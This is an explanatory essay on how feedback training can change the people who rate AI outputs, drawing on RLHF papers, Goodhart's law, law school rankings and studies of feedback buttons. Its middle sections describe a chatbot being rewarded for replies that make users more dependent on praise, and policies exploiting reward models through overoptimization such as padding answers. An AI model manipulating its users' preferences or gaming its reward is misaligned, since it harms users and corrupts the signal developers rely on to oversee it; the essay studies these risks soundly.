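# How Learning from Human Feedback Changes the People Who Give It

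## Reactivity and learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's reactions to the systems' outputs. A reaction can be a rating from one to five, a thumbs up, a heart, or a choice between two answers, among other forms. A system's feedback signal is the set of recorded reactions it learns from. It comes from raters, whom developers pay or recruit to judge outputs for training, and from users, who use the system for their own purposes and whose clicks may become training data.

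People often change what they do or say because others measure, observe or evaluate them. Social scientists call this reactivity. In 1957, the psychologist Donald Campbell described a reactive measure as one that changes the thing it measures. For example, a weigh-in at the start of a diet trial can make a person eat less before any treatment begins. Institutions react too, as law schools did when a magazine began to rank them.

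According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, psychologists usually assume that filling in a questionnaire does not change a person's thoughts, feelings or behaviour, but there is increasingly strong evidence that it sometimes does. Data from everyday software use seems less likely to be affected. The social-research textbook *Bit by Bit* points out that people generally do not know that a service is recording them, or are so used to it that it no longer affects what they do. This may well be true of search queries, but it is less obviously true of a heart button, because pressing it is already an act of evaluation, and the developer may then change the system in response.

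### How training on feedback works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the procedure that later work on language models adopted. They wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs without writing down a score for them to maximize. A person compared two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked which was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy, the program's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, towards behaviour that the reward model scored highly. The person compared clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeated. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could judge. Because the reward model scored most of the behaviour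 in the person's place, about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same cycle to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model.

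The link between a choice and a score is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of answers a and b. The probability that a person prefers a is then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a and b have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks a over b is 50%. It rises to about 73% if a scores 1 higher and about 88% if a scores 2 higher. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters pick a over b, a's score should end up about 1 higher than b's.

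Developers deliberately create a feedback loop by having people judge the output of the newly trained system. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the responses being judged come from the model in training or a closely related one, so teams collect it in repeated batches. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. Chat applications also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers or to rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Depending on the application, the developer trains on the results or only uses them to compare models. If the developer trains on them, the people who supply the labels in one round may have spent months reading output from models trained in earlier rounds.

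### The assumption of a fixed preference

This procedure treats a label as a noisy reading of a preference that existed beforehand and doesn't change. Christiano and colleagues describe the reward as a "latent factor" behind the person's judgments. They pooled all comparisons, old and new, in one database, as though the same preference had produced them all. They allowed for error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, and they chose learning algorithms that could cope with a reward estimate that shifts during training, but they did not allow for the person's preferences changing. This was a reasonable simplification for their experiments, because contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and no experiment with real feedback needed more than about five hours of human time.

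Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this the stable target assumption. They drop it by letting the score of an answer depend on the rater's state s, so that r(a) becomes r(a | s). Each label then follows the Bradley–Terry formula for the rater's state at that moment, and the reward model fits the average over the states in the data. Suppose half the labels come from rested raters, for whom answer a scores 1 higher than answer b, and half from tired raters, for whom it scores 0.5 lower. Rested raters choose a 73% of the time and tired raters 38%, which averages to about 55%. The reward model therefore learns a gap of about 0.2, which is not the gap for either group.

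Collecting more labels tends to average out the effects of such states if they vary independently around a stable preference. If they persistently push labels in one direction, more labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, and do not show that strain on raters has shifted any deployed model.

Raters may also not always have a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that when people judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support, they often form a preference on the spot or answer without having one. In their data, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that assuming raters have real preferences works reasonably well when raters share a clear criterion,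 already hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them, as in many comparisons between a plainly better and a plainly worse answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their choices by secretly swapping the preference they had expressed between two texts. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

Neither result is evidence of reactivity, since labels can be this unreliable even when giving them has changed no one, but both make it easier to see how reactivity could arise. A preference that someone forms while looking at a screen is likely to depend on what is on the screen. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface as well as the person's latent preferences. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz,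 Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person, the interface and the agent, and notes that for matters of taste a true reward function might not exist. Lambert writes that human preferences "constantly drift", and lists how repeated labelling shifts the labeller's own preferences among the field's open questions.

### Three kinds of change

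Suppose a chatbot has a heart button under every reply. In January, users press it on 40% of the chatbot's warm, encouraging replies. The developer trains the chatbot on the hearts, and by June the figure is 49%. The rise could have several quite different causes.

It may be a *report change*, in which people answer differently although their opinion of what they are judging is the same. For example, users may think the same of warm replies as they did in January, but have worked out that hearts steer the chatbot and now press them tactically to keep its replies from becoming curt. Or a redesign may have moved the heart next to the text box, where users tap it more often.

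In a *judgment change*, people come to see, want or value things differently, and their feedback changes to match. Someone who found the encouraging tone cloying in January may like it by June and find plainer replies cold. The hearts they then give encouraging replies are sincere, and a reward model that predicts those hearts is right about what they currently like.

In a *composition change*, the answers shift because different people, or people in different situations, now give them. Nobody's mind or habits need to change. Suppose the app began with 1,000 users who all receive the same number of warm replies. Half of them heart 60% of those replies and half heart 20%, so the overall rate is 40%. If 300 of the less enthusiastic half stop using the app, the rate among the remaining users is 49%. The rate can also rise without anyone leaving, if people who used to open the app for work begin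 to open it on lonely evenings.

The reward model receives only the hearts, so it cannot distinguish these histories, and in a real product all of them may be happening at once. Yet they call for different responses. After a report change, the system learns something false about its users. After a composition change, it learns something true only of the users who stayed. Judgment change is harder to assess, because the system learns something true that its own earlier output may have helped bring about. Whether that is a harm depends on the case, since people also acquire tastes from friends and teachers without anyone objecting.

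*Reflexive Measurement* (Michelson, 2022), a philosophical essay on the social sciences, makes a similar distinction. A sociologist who flies people to New York to ask their opinion of the city may change that opinion. If the US immigration enforcement agency phones people to ask whether they are undocumented, the number of undocumented people stays the same, but the answers are no longer reliable evidence of it. Michelson adds that many people might refuse any survey from that agency, which would change who is in the sample. He concludes that statistical correction cannot solve such problems without a model of how the instrument affects the answers. A fixed allowance for random error, like the 10% in the original feedback experiments, does not model that effect.

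### How Goodhart's law differs

A feedback signal can also fail when the people who give it haven't changed. Goodhart's law, stated by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen when a proxy stands in for a goal. The proxy may correlate imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. Strong optimization may reach a range where the correlation no longer holds. The proxy may also correlate with the goal without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives the example of answers that are both longer and better because they are more informative, so lengthening them only to raise the reward model's score doesn't improve them. Finally, an agent may deliberately manipulate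 the proxy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which opinions of the model's answers stay constant. A language model can give three answers to a prompt. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third, with an acceptability of 0.4, appears only 2% of the time. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound on ordinary output. But a policy that simply maximizes the score will always give the third answer, which is the worst.

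Gao and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in experiments that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold score rose at first as the policy moved away from its starting point and then declined. Because the gold model did not change, reactivity had no part in the decline. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

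Reactivity does not require optimization; a questionnaire can change a person even if nobody is trying to raise the score. Reactivity and proxy failure overlap when people learn to game a target, because they are reacting to a measure and making it a worse proxy at the same time. The difference matters most for what new data can fix. If the reward model is wrong about people who have not changed, new labels on the new outputs can expose the error, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. If the people have changed, the new labels reflect their changed preferences. The reward model may then predict those labels very well, and testing its accuracy on recent choices would not reveal the problem.

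### Accidental and rewarded change

Some changes in people's answers are side effects of a design. The designer who moved the heart button next to the text box may only have wanted to save space. The new position leads people to give more hearts, but no part of the training process favoured it for that reason.

Training on the hearts can also change the users who give them. Suppose that some of the chatbot's replies leave users a little more dependent on praise, and that those users press the heart more often in later weeks. If the training credits those replies with the later hearts, it will make such replies more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system having any concept of a user's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They argue that existing alignment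 methods assume static preferences and can therefore implicitly reward a system for influencing them.

Later hearts can reward a policy for changing its users only if its outputs affect how people respond afterwards and the training objective counts those later responses. A policy that learns from single replies, each scored at once by a frozen reward model, does not meet the second condition. It may still change its users, but within that round of training it gets no reward from their later hearts. Such an accidental effect has no particular reason to grow as optimization continues, whereas a rewarded one does. The remedies also differ. Moving the heart button back to its old place removes the extra presses that its position caused, but does little about replies that get hearts by changing the reader. To address those, the developer has to change what the training counts.

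## How law school rankings changed schools and the people who rated them

The news magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed 136 law school administrators and faculty members in two waves to learn how the ranking had affected the schools. Their study, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), became a standard reference on how public measures change the institutions they measure.

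Law schools suited a study of how rankings change schools because U.S. News had close to a monopoly on ranking them. Half a dozen prominent outlets rank business schools, which makes it harder to trace a change to any one list. The law school list was also fairly new, and Espeland recalls in an interview, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), that people with long careers could describe their schools before and after it arrived. Some schools praised the project but declined to take part because they worried about what a study might do to them.

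Interviews are good evidence of how people explained their own decisions, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking caused, since law schools were already competing for students before 1990. Later statistical studies give better estimates of the size of some effects.

*A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings* (Kaidesoja, 2022) describes the 2014 formula, whose basic structure had changed little since the 1990s. Reputation made up 40% of a school's score, admissions selectivity 25%, graduates' success in finding work 20%, and faculty resources 15%. The magazine put the indicators on a standard scale, added them up with these weights, rescaled the totals to a maximum of 100, and ranked the schools by score.

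### Self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration

Espeland and Sauder attribute the schools' reactions to two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. If a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. For law schools, the false belief is that two nearly identical schools differ in quality, and Espeland and Sauder found four ways the ranking could make them differ.

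A ranking could change schools through outsiders, above all applicants. The differences behind the ranks were often tiny. Stake's *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation* (2006) points out that in the 2005 ranking, the schools in 58th and 83rd place were closer in overall score than the schools in first and second. If applicants with high scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) nevertheless choose the school in 58th place, its median LSAT score rises. The formula counts that median, so the next ranking reflects a real difference between the schools. Espeland and Sauder cite the University of Texas, whose law school fell from 18th to 29th. A law school's teachers and courses seldom change enough to explain such a fall, but applicants and donors who know little else about the school will notice the new number.

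Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, estimated how strongly applicants respond. A school whose overall score rose by 17 points, about one standard deviation, could expect its median LSAT score to rise by about one point the next year, and by about 2.5 points after five years if it kept the better score. They cautioned that some other event, such as a large donation, could raise both numbers. They found no evidence that employers responded to the ranking in the salaries they paid or the share of graduates they hired.

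The ranking could also be self-fulfilling. Respondents to the magazine's reputation survey might consult last year's list before judging a school, and university leaders might give more money to a law school that had risen, helping it rise again. And schools could change to fit the formula. A school that used to look for applicants with unusual experience might start selecting on test scores, and so become more like the schools that score well under the formula.

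The other mechanism, commensuration, turns different qualities into amounts on one scale. A school that trains public defenders for one region and a school that trains corporate lawyers for national firms once had little reason to compare themselves. A single list gives each an exact rank, and one can rise only if another falls. It also draws attention to whatever the formula includes. As Kaidesoja notes, the formula had no indicator for teaching quality, students' well-being or a school's ties to its community.

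The choice of scale can determine which school ranks first. In Stake's example, three schools score 10, 2 and 0 on one criterion and 4, 5 and 6 on another. Adding their ranks on the two criteria produces a three-way tie. Adding their points gives 14, 7 and 6, so the first school wins easily. Giving the criteria equal weight requires standardizing the scores first, which puts the third school slightly ahead of the first. All three methods are valid, but each values one quality differently relative to the other, and a reader of the final list cannot tell which method the ranker chose.

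In the 2021 interview, Espeland said the 2007 account had underplayed how numbers help produce the thing they measure. Sauder thought the next question was how schools had come to take rankings for granted. By then, universities routinely asked candidates for dean what they would do about the school's rank or reputation.

### How the schools responded

Espeland and Sauder sort the effects into three groups: schools moved resources, redefined people's work and gamed the numbers. Their later article for general readers, *Rating the Rankings* (2009), gives examples of all three.

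Schools shifted money toward what the ranking formula counted. Many spent more on merit scholarships for applicants with high test scores and less on need-based scholarships. Many also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for people who might fill in the reputation survey. Administrators told the interviewers they would rather have used the money for teaching or lower tuition, but could not risk a fall in rank. One dean said that staff now asked "How will this affect our ranking?" about almost every decision.

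Admissions figures changed as these accounts would predict. Starting with the 2005 ranking, U.S. News replaced the median LSAT score with a combination of the 25th and 75th percentiles. Stake reports that over seven years the score at the 25th percentile rose by an average of 0.47 points a year, and the score at the 75th by 0.22. A school can raise its 25th percentile by rejecting applicants with lower scores, but it has less control over the 75th because most schools would already have accepted nearly everyone who could raise it. Stake concedes that a larger pool of qualified applicants may explain part of the increase.

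The ranking also changed the work of careers staff, who had once spent much of their time counselling students and cultivating employers. They now spent more time tracking down every graduate, because a graduate whose job the school did not know about could lower its employment figure. Some felt torn between advising students to wait for a better job and advising them to take the first offer in time for the ranking's deadline. Staff whose figures did not improve could lose their jobs.

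In this literature, gaming means improving a number without improving what it is supposed to measure. Some law schools moved students with lower test scores into part-time programmes, which the formula did not count. Others encouraged professors to take leave in the spring, because U.S. News calculated the student–faculty ratio in the autumn. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, which raised the share of alumni who gave.

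The ranking also had benefits. Applicants face an expensive choice with little first-hand knowledge, and the ranking gave them comparable information that had been hard to find. Supporters add that it held schools accountable for poor results. Espeland and Sauder's evidence is stronger on whether schools changed than on whether students were taught better or worse as a result. The ranking did not measure teaching quality, and the interviews could not establish whether it had changed.

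### The reputation survey

The schools were reacting to a measure of themselves, but the magazine asked the people who filled in the reputation survey to judge other schools. It then used their answers to build a ranking that they would read the following spring.

According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of the U.S. News Law School Academic Reputation Scores* (Jones, 2013), U.S. News sent a questionnaire each autumn to four people at every accredited law school: the dean, the associate dean for academic affairs, the chair of the hiring committee and the most recently tenured professor. They rated each school from 1 ("marginal") to 5 ("outstanding") or ticked "don't know". Between 60% and 70% usually replied. Reputation made up 40% of a school's overall score, with 25% coming from this survey and 15% from a similar survey of lawyers and judges.

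A conscientious respondent therefore had to judge close to 200 schools. Espeland and Sauder's interviewees admitted that they knew little about most of them and that past rankings influenced their answers. The brochures did little to help, and one dean recycled them unopened. This behaviour fits a more general pattern cited by Kaidesoja, that people rely most on others' status as a clue to quality when they are unsure about that quality.

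If respondents consult the ranking, the survey partly returns to U.S. News what it published earlier. Stake calls this an echo effect. The law professor Richard Schmalbeck had looked for such an effect in *The Durability of Law School Reputation* (1998) and concluded that overall rank had little or no influence on how academics rated schools. Stake tested the question again on rankings from 1990 to 2004. Let A be a school's place by academic reputation and U its place in the overall ranking. One of Stake's regressions was

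A(this year) − A(next year) = c + b × (A(this year) − U(this year)).

If b is positive, reputation moves towards rank. For the years before 1997, b was about 0.10. Ignoring the constant c, a school that was 10th by reputation but 20th overall would slip about one place, to 11th, in the next reputation survey. For the later years, b was about 0.03, which Stake could not distinguish from zero, the value at which a gap between reputation and rank does not predict any movement in reputation.

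Stake had predicted that the echo would fade, because reputations that follow rank end up close to it and then have less room to move. That explains smaller movements, but not by itself a smaller b, which is the movement for each place of difference between reputation and rank. Perhaps the remaining gaps were at schools about which respondents had firm opinions of their own.

Chance could produce some of this pattern even if no respondent had ever read the magazine. A school whose survey average happens to come out too high one year will look better by reputation than it does overall, and its reputation will probably fall back the next year anyway. Stake and Alexeev returned to the question with more data and a method that allows for lasting differences between schools and for the tendency of reputations to persist. They still found that a school's overall score predicted its later academic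 reputation. To check whether professors might instead be reacting to the LSAT figures on the same page, they included both numbers in the analysis. The overall score still predicted reputation and the LSAT did not, although the result was less clear when they used rank instead of the score.

The effect was small from one year to the next. By their estimate, a school's overall score had to rise by about 17 points to raise its academic reputation by 0.1 on the five-point scale the following year. A rise of about 6 points would have the same effect over five years if the school sustained it. Even a 0.1 increase could move a school in the middle of the list up about five places.

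Most of the evidence for an echo came from the 96 schools that had never been in the top 40. Stake and Alexeev detected none among the 52 that had, though their method is unreliable with so few schools. This difference makes sense if academics know more about leading schools and so need the ranking less. But it does not quite match the earlier study, in which the ranking's influence was strongest for the 17 schools that had been at the top in 1990. Stake and Alexeev suggest that readers were already following the top of the list closely before 1998, when the reputation data in the later study began.

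Jones instead looked for schools whose rank and reputation had disagreed for at least four years in a row, a gap that a one-year fluke cannot easily explain. Across all 172 schools in the data, the average reputation score fell by 0.09 between 1998 and 2013. Scores at the 21 schools with a persistently poor rank for their reputation fell at a rate equivalent to 0.23 over the whole period. Scores at the 23 schools with a persistently good rank for their reputation rose at a rate of 0.14 while they had that advantage and fell at a rate of 0.15 when they did not.

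Schmalbeck was nevertheless right that reputations are durable. In a typical year more than half of the schools in Jones's data kept the same reputation score. In 2013 the University of Oregon was 94th overall but would have been 51st on academic reputation alone. It had ranked well below its reputation every year since 1998, yet its reputation score fell by only 0.1 over that period. Together, the studies support the view that reputation scores drift slowly towards rank, most strongly where respondents know least, but not the view that academics simply copy the list.

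### What kind of change the echo was

Rankings could influence later reputation scores through any of the three kinds of change that a feedback signal can undergo. A professor who reads that a school has risen may think better of it and rate it higher, which is a judgment change. Another professor may admire a rival school as much as ever but rate it lower to protect their own school, which is a report change. Jones found that over 60% of schools finished the period with lower scores than they started with, and that the schools with the highest scores fell most. Tactical rating would produce this pattern, but so might standards that gradually became harsher, and schools near the top of a scale also have more room to fall.

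Stake found that the ranking affected practising lawyers' ratings less than academics' ratings in the early years and more in later years. A change in the composition of the lawyers surveyed could explain this. By the later years, students who had used U.S. News to choose their schools had become lawyers, and some of them were presumably answering the survey. The lawyers' average ratings could therefore have come to follow the ranking more closely even if it had not become more influential with any individual lawyer.

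An echo makes a score look better supported than it is. Stake and Alexeev imagine a magazine whose ranking gives 10% weight to graduates' employment and 30% each to the opinions of applicants, lawyers and law teachers. At first the ranking combines four sources of information. If the magazine becomes so influential that all three groups take their opinions from it, employment is the only independent source left, yet it still gets only 10% of the weight in the published formula. Changing the weights would not restore the lost information. Stake and Alexeev present this as an extreme case, beyond anything they found in the real ranking.

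### The withdrawal of 2022 and the new formula

Protests against the rankings had achieved little for years. In 2007, twelve colleges refused to complete the magazine's reputation survey, but in the 2021 interview Espeland still saw no sign of meaningful disruption. In November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would stop supplying data to U.S. News. Its dean argued that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving aid to students in need. Harvard withdrew the same day, and dozens of other law schools followed.

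U.S. News could still rank schools that withdrew, because schools must publish much of the necessary data to keep their accreditation. Yale still tied with Stanford for first place in the 2023 ranking. But the magazine changed its formula, cutting the weight of the two reputation surveys from 40% to 25%, reducing the weight of test scores and grades, and dropping spending per student. Employment and results on the bar exam, which graduates must pass to practise, now made up 58% of the score.

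Schools then began to move up and down the list much more than before, even near the top, where the same 14 schools had held their places for decades. Stake and Alexeev had argued years earlier that components influenced by the ranking make it slow to change, so one would expect less stability once reputation counted for less. Schools' incentives also changed, because tracing every graduate matters more under the new formula than it did when Espeland and Sauder interviewed the people doing it.

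### When people do not know the formula

Law schools knew the weights and could work out how much an extra LSAT point would help their ranking. Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021), based on more than three years of interviews, observation and archival research, describes an online labour platform where freelancers could not make such calculations. The platform introduced a secret scoring algorithm to distinguish more clearly between freelancers. A freelancer's score affected access to work, but freelancers could not tell which actions raised it or when the criteria had changed.

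They reacted anyway. Some experimented to find out what would improve their scores, while others used the platform less to protect their scores. Their choices depended on how successful they already were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their scores had recently dropped. Keeping the criteria secret made the score hard to game deliberately, but people still changed their behaviour, and the changes were harder to predict because people were acting on guesses.

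### From rankings to learning systems

In feedback training, the counterpart of a law school that chases its LSAT score is the model, since it is the thing being judged, rather than the rater or user who supplies the feedback. A model that learns to produce longer answers because the reward model scores them highly is doing something like a school that uses scholarships to raise its LSAT scores. Some raters are also judged, when a developer screens them by how often they agree with others, but their main task is to judge something else.

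The respondents to the reputation survey are therefore the closer match to people who rate chatbots. They judged many schools they knew little about, and their answers helped produce a ranking that influenced their later answers. A user who rates a chatbot's replies after months of reading replies shaped by earlier ratings is in a similar loop. The survey also suggests looking for an effect in questions on which people have few opinions of their own.

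The ranking was public, so a professor could see that a school had fallen to 94th and decide to ignore it. Users rarely see a reward model's scores. They encounter its influence only through changes in the replies, which aren't marked as products of earlier ratings, so they have less chance to discount that influence. Users who try to steer the system have to guess how it uses their clicks, much as Rahman's freelancers guessed at their scores.

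The law school loop was also slow. U.S. News collected opinions once a year, and researchers needed more than a decade of rankings to find a drift of a few tenths of a point. A chatbot can respond to a user many times in an evening, and its developer can retrain it several times a year. More rounds give an effect more chances to build up, but we cannot use the law school figures to estimate how large it would be in each round. U.S. News also did not adjust its list to make professors agree with it. Its influence on their opinions was accidental, whereas training can reward a chatbot for influencing its users.

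Every reader of U.S. News saw the same list, which tended to pull their opinions towards the same order. Stake and Jones could detect this drift because they knew which direction to look in. A chatbot that adapts to each user may make one person fonder of reassurance and another fonder of blunt criticism. These changes could cancel out in the average rating, and a study like Stake and Jones's would then detect neither.

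## How the feedback interface changes what people report

The law school reputation survey gave respondents five numbers and a "don't know" box, but chatbot users often get only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Someone who finds a reply accurate but condescending must choose which opinion to report, or press neither button. The developer can't tell the reason for the click or its absence. A developer can therefore change the feedback by changing the buttons, the wording of the question or the information on the screen, even if users' opinions of the chatbot stay the same.

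### What the buttons make easy

An affordance is what a design makes easy, hard or impossible for the person using it. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, and the design researcher Donald Norman later applied it to technology. Few designs simply permit or prevent an action, so the sociologist Jenny Davis divided affordances into six mechanisms. A design can request or demand something of the user. It can encourage, discourage or refuse something the user wants to do. It can allow an action without pushing people towards or away from it.

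In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) applied these mechanisms to ChatGPT's feedback features. In May 2023, each reply came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and pressing either one opened a box for written comments. Users who asked ChatGPT to regenerate a reply could also say whether the new version was better, worse or the same.

| Mechanism | Example in ChatGPT's feedback features |
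|---|---|
| Request | Checkboxes invite users to sort their comments by whether a reply was helpful, honest and harmless |
| Demand | People must use ChatGPT before they can give feedback through it |
| Encourage | Thumbs and ratings of regenerated replies take little effort |
| Discourage | Nothing in the interface helps users discuss replies or respond as a group |
| Refuse | Users cannot change feedback after sending it |
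| Allow | Users remain free to discuss ChatGPT on social media and forums |

People cannot change their feedback after they give it, which favours first impressions. Someone who gives a confident answer a thumbs up and learns the next day that it was wrong cannot take the rating back. They could ask again and rate the new reply, but it would probably be worded differently, so they would be rating a different answer.

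Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, online forums and the research platform Prolific. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs, which were the easiest and least informative form of feedback, 63% had rated a regenerated reply, and 29% had written a comment. About 53% of those who used the thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, compared with 26% of those who wrote comments.

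The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on a particular use, report a bug or suggest a feature. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive on the list, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs and new risks when it launched ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design of the feedback features. That is plausible, but their survey had no comparison group with a different interface, and users may have run into more bugs than ethical problems.

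An interface also affects who responds. Davis's framework covers whether people notice and understand a feature, can use it, and have a social position that gives them the standing to do so. Among 78 respondents who had used none of the three forms of feedback, the most common reason was that they did not know they could. Daily users of ChatGPT were somewhat more likely than others to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people with experience of other AI tools were somewhat more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. The sample was mostly young, male and interested in AI, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT's users as a whole.

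By May 2024, ChatGPT was offering preset categories after a thumbs down and sometimes asking users to choose between two replies. New formats like these may change the mix of people who give feedback.

### How people understand a thumb

People also have to work out what a feedback button is for. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined this with the online marketplace eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They reviewed 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback. Nearly all of those 32 asked for complaints, but they asked for praise less often or in less detail. The researchers then had 24 eBay staff assess some of these designs and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers try a prototype. Each participant imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate reply, and showed how they would report it to the company.

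Participants readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful reply. When the imagined problem was more serious or seemed technical, some looked instead for a "report" option or customer support, because they assumed the thumbs were only for voting. This could bias the thumbs data even if everyone managed to complain somewhere. Suppose 20 users want to complain that replies were useless and 20 that replies were harmful. If half of the second group use a separate report form, the thumbs record 20 complaints about usefulness and 10 about harm. A reward model trained only on thumbs would then underestimate how often harm bothers users relative to uselessness.

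Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. Some thought the thumbs applied to the reply they had just received, and others to the whole feature. The confusion was worst when a reply combined text with a list of recommended products. A user who liked the text but not the products might press thumbs down, and a developer who treated the click as a rating of the text would train the system to avoid writing the user liked.

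Other rating designs also caused problems. Participants mostly preferred a thumbs up or down to a five-star scale, which one said had "too many shades of gray". A flag next to the thumbs confused some people, who could not see how it differed from a thumbs down.

The wording of the follow-up form influenced what people thought they could say. A comment box labelled "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)" led some participants to think it was only for problems missing from the preset list. They seemed to take "unsafe" to mean a risk of physical injury, so they probably would not have used it to report online harassment. Some existing products had no preset for bias, offence or harm. Frik and colleagues warn that users of such a form may not realise the company wants to hear about these problems. They also advise against labelling the thumbs "like" and "dislike" because this could focus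 people on a reply's appeal or usefulness and away from its possible harms, although they did not test this.

The study had thirteen participants describe imaginary problems, so it can reveal misunderstandings but not how common they are. The researchers also changed the prototype between sessions, so participants did not all see the same design. The most useful lesson for developers is that a low rate of complaints about harm may mean that users saw little harm, or that they did not think the thumb rating was meant for reporting it.

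### What people see when they answer

Earlier experiments had shown that ratings depend on what else is on the screen. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film recommendation site MovieLens to rate films they had rated before. They showed some films with a predicted rating that they had secretly raised or lowered by one star, and users' new ratings moved towards it. Ten years later, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a social news site. They gave randomly chosen new comments a single upvote. This made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by an average of 25%. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other users tended to correct them.

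An interface can have even more influence when people construct a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a classic finding cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, people who choose option A over option B give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. Developers could therefore get opposite results from the same raters depending on whether they collect choices or ratings. The earlier finding that people often fail to notice when someone has swapped their choices is consistent with people constructing preferences on the spot.

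Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of constructed preferences in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. Both versions of a harmless question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6.2. For a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and one rater gave one version 100 and the other 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have seen real differences between them.

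Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey to check for similar effects, in which fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average shift was 17.7 points, and only one of the two pairs showed a statistically significant difference. Two people (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. It is hard to see how the average could be that large if so few people moved that far, so the survey is best treated as a pilot.

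Developers can also change the signal after collecting it, by choosing whose answers to keep. This is the background to the finding that leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of that rater's scores.

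An inconsistency value near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Dropping inconsistent raters therefore raises the average harm score as well as reducing noise.

This measure compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, so a rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 95 looks more consistent than one who pays closer attention and scores requests for safety advice differently from requests for instructions. This may explain some of the link between consistency and harshness.

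In a simulation with panels of five raters, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, compared with drawing from all raters. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some verdicts evidently depend on who is on the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

None of these studies can cleanly separate changes in what people report from changes in what they think. Seeing an upvote on a comment might improve a reader's opinion of it, or make the reader more willing to upvote it too. When people form a preference only when asked, there may be no earlier opinion to compare their answer with. To isolate the effect on reports, researchers would need to know people's goals before asking them anything.

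### Same goal, different answers

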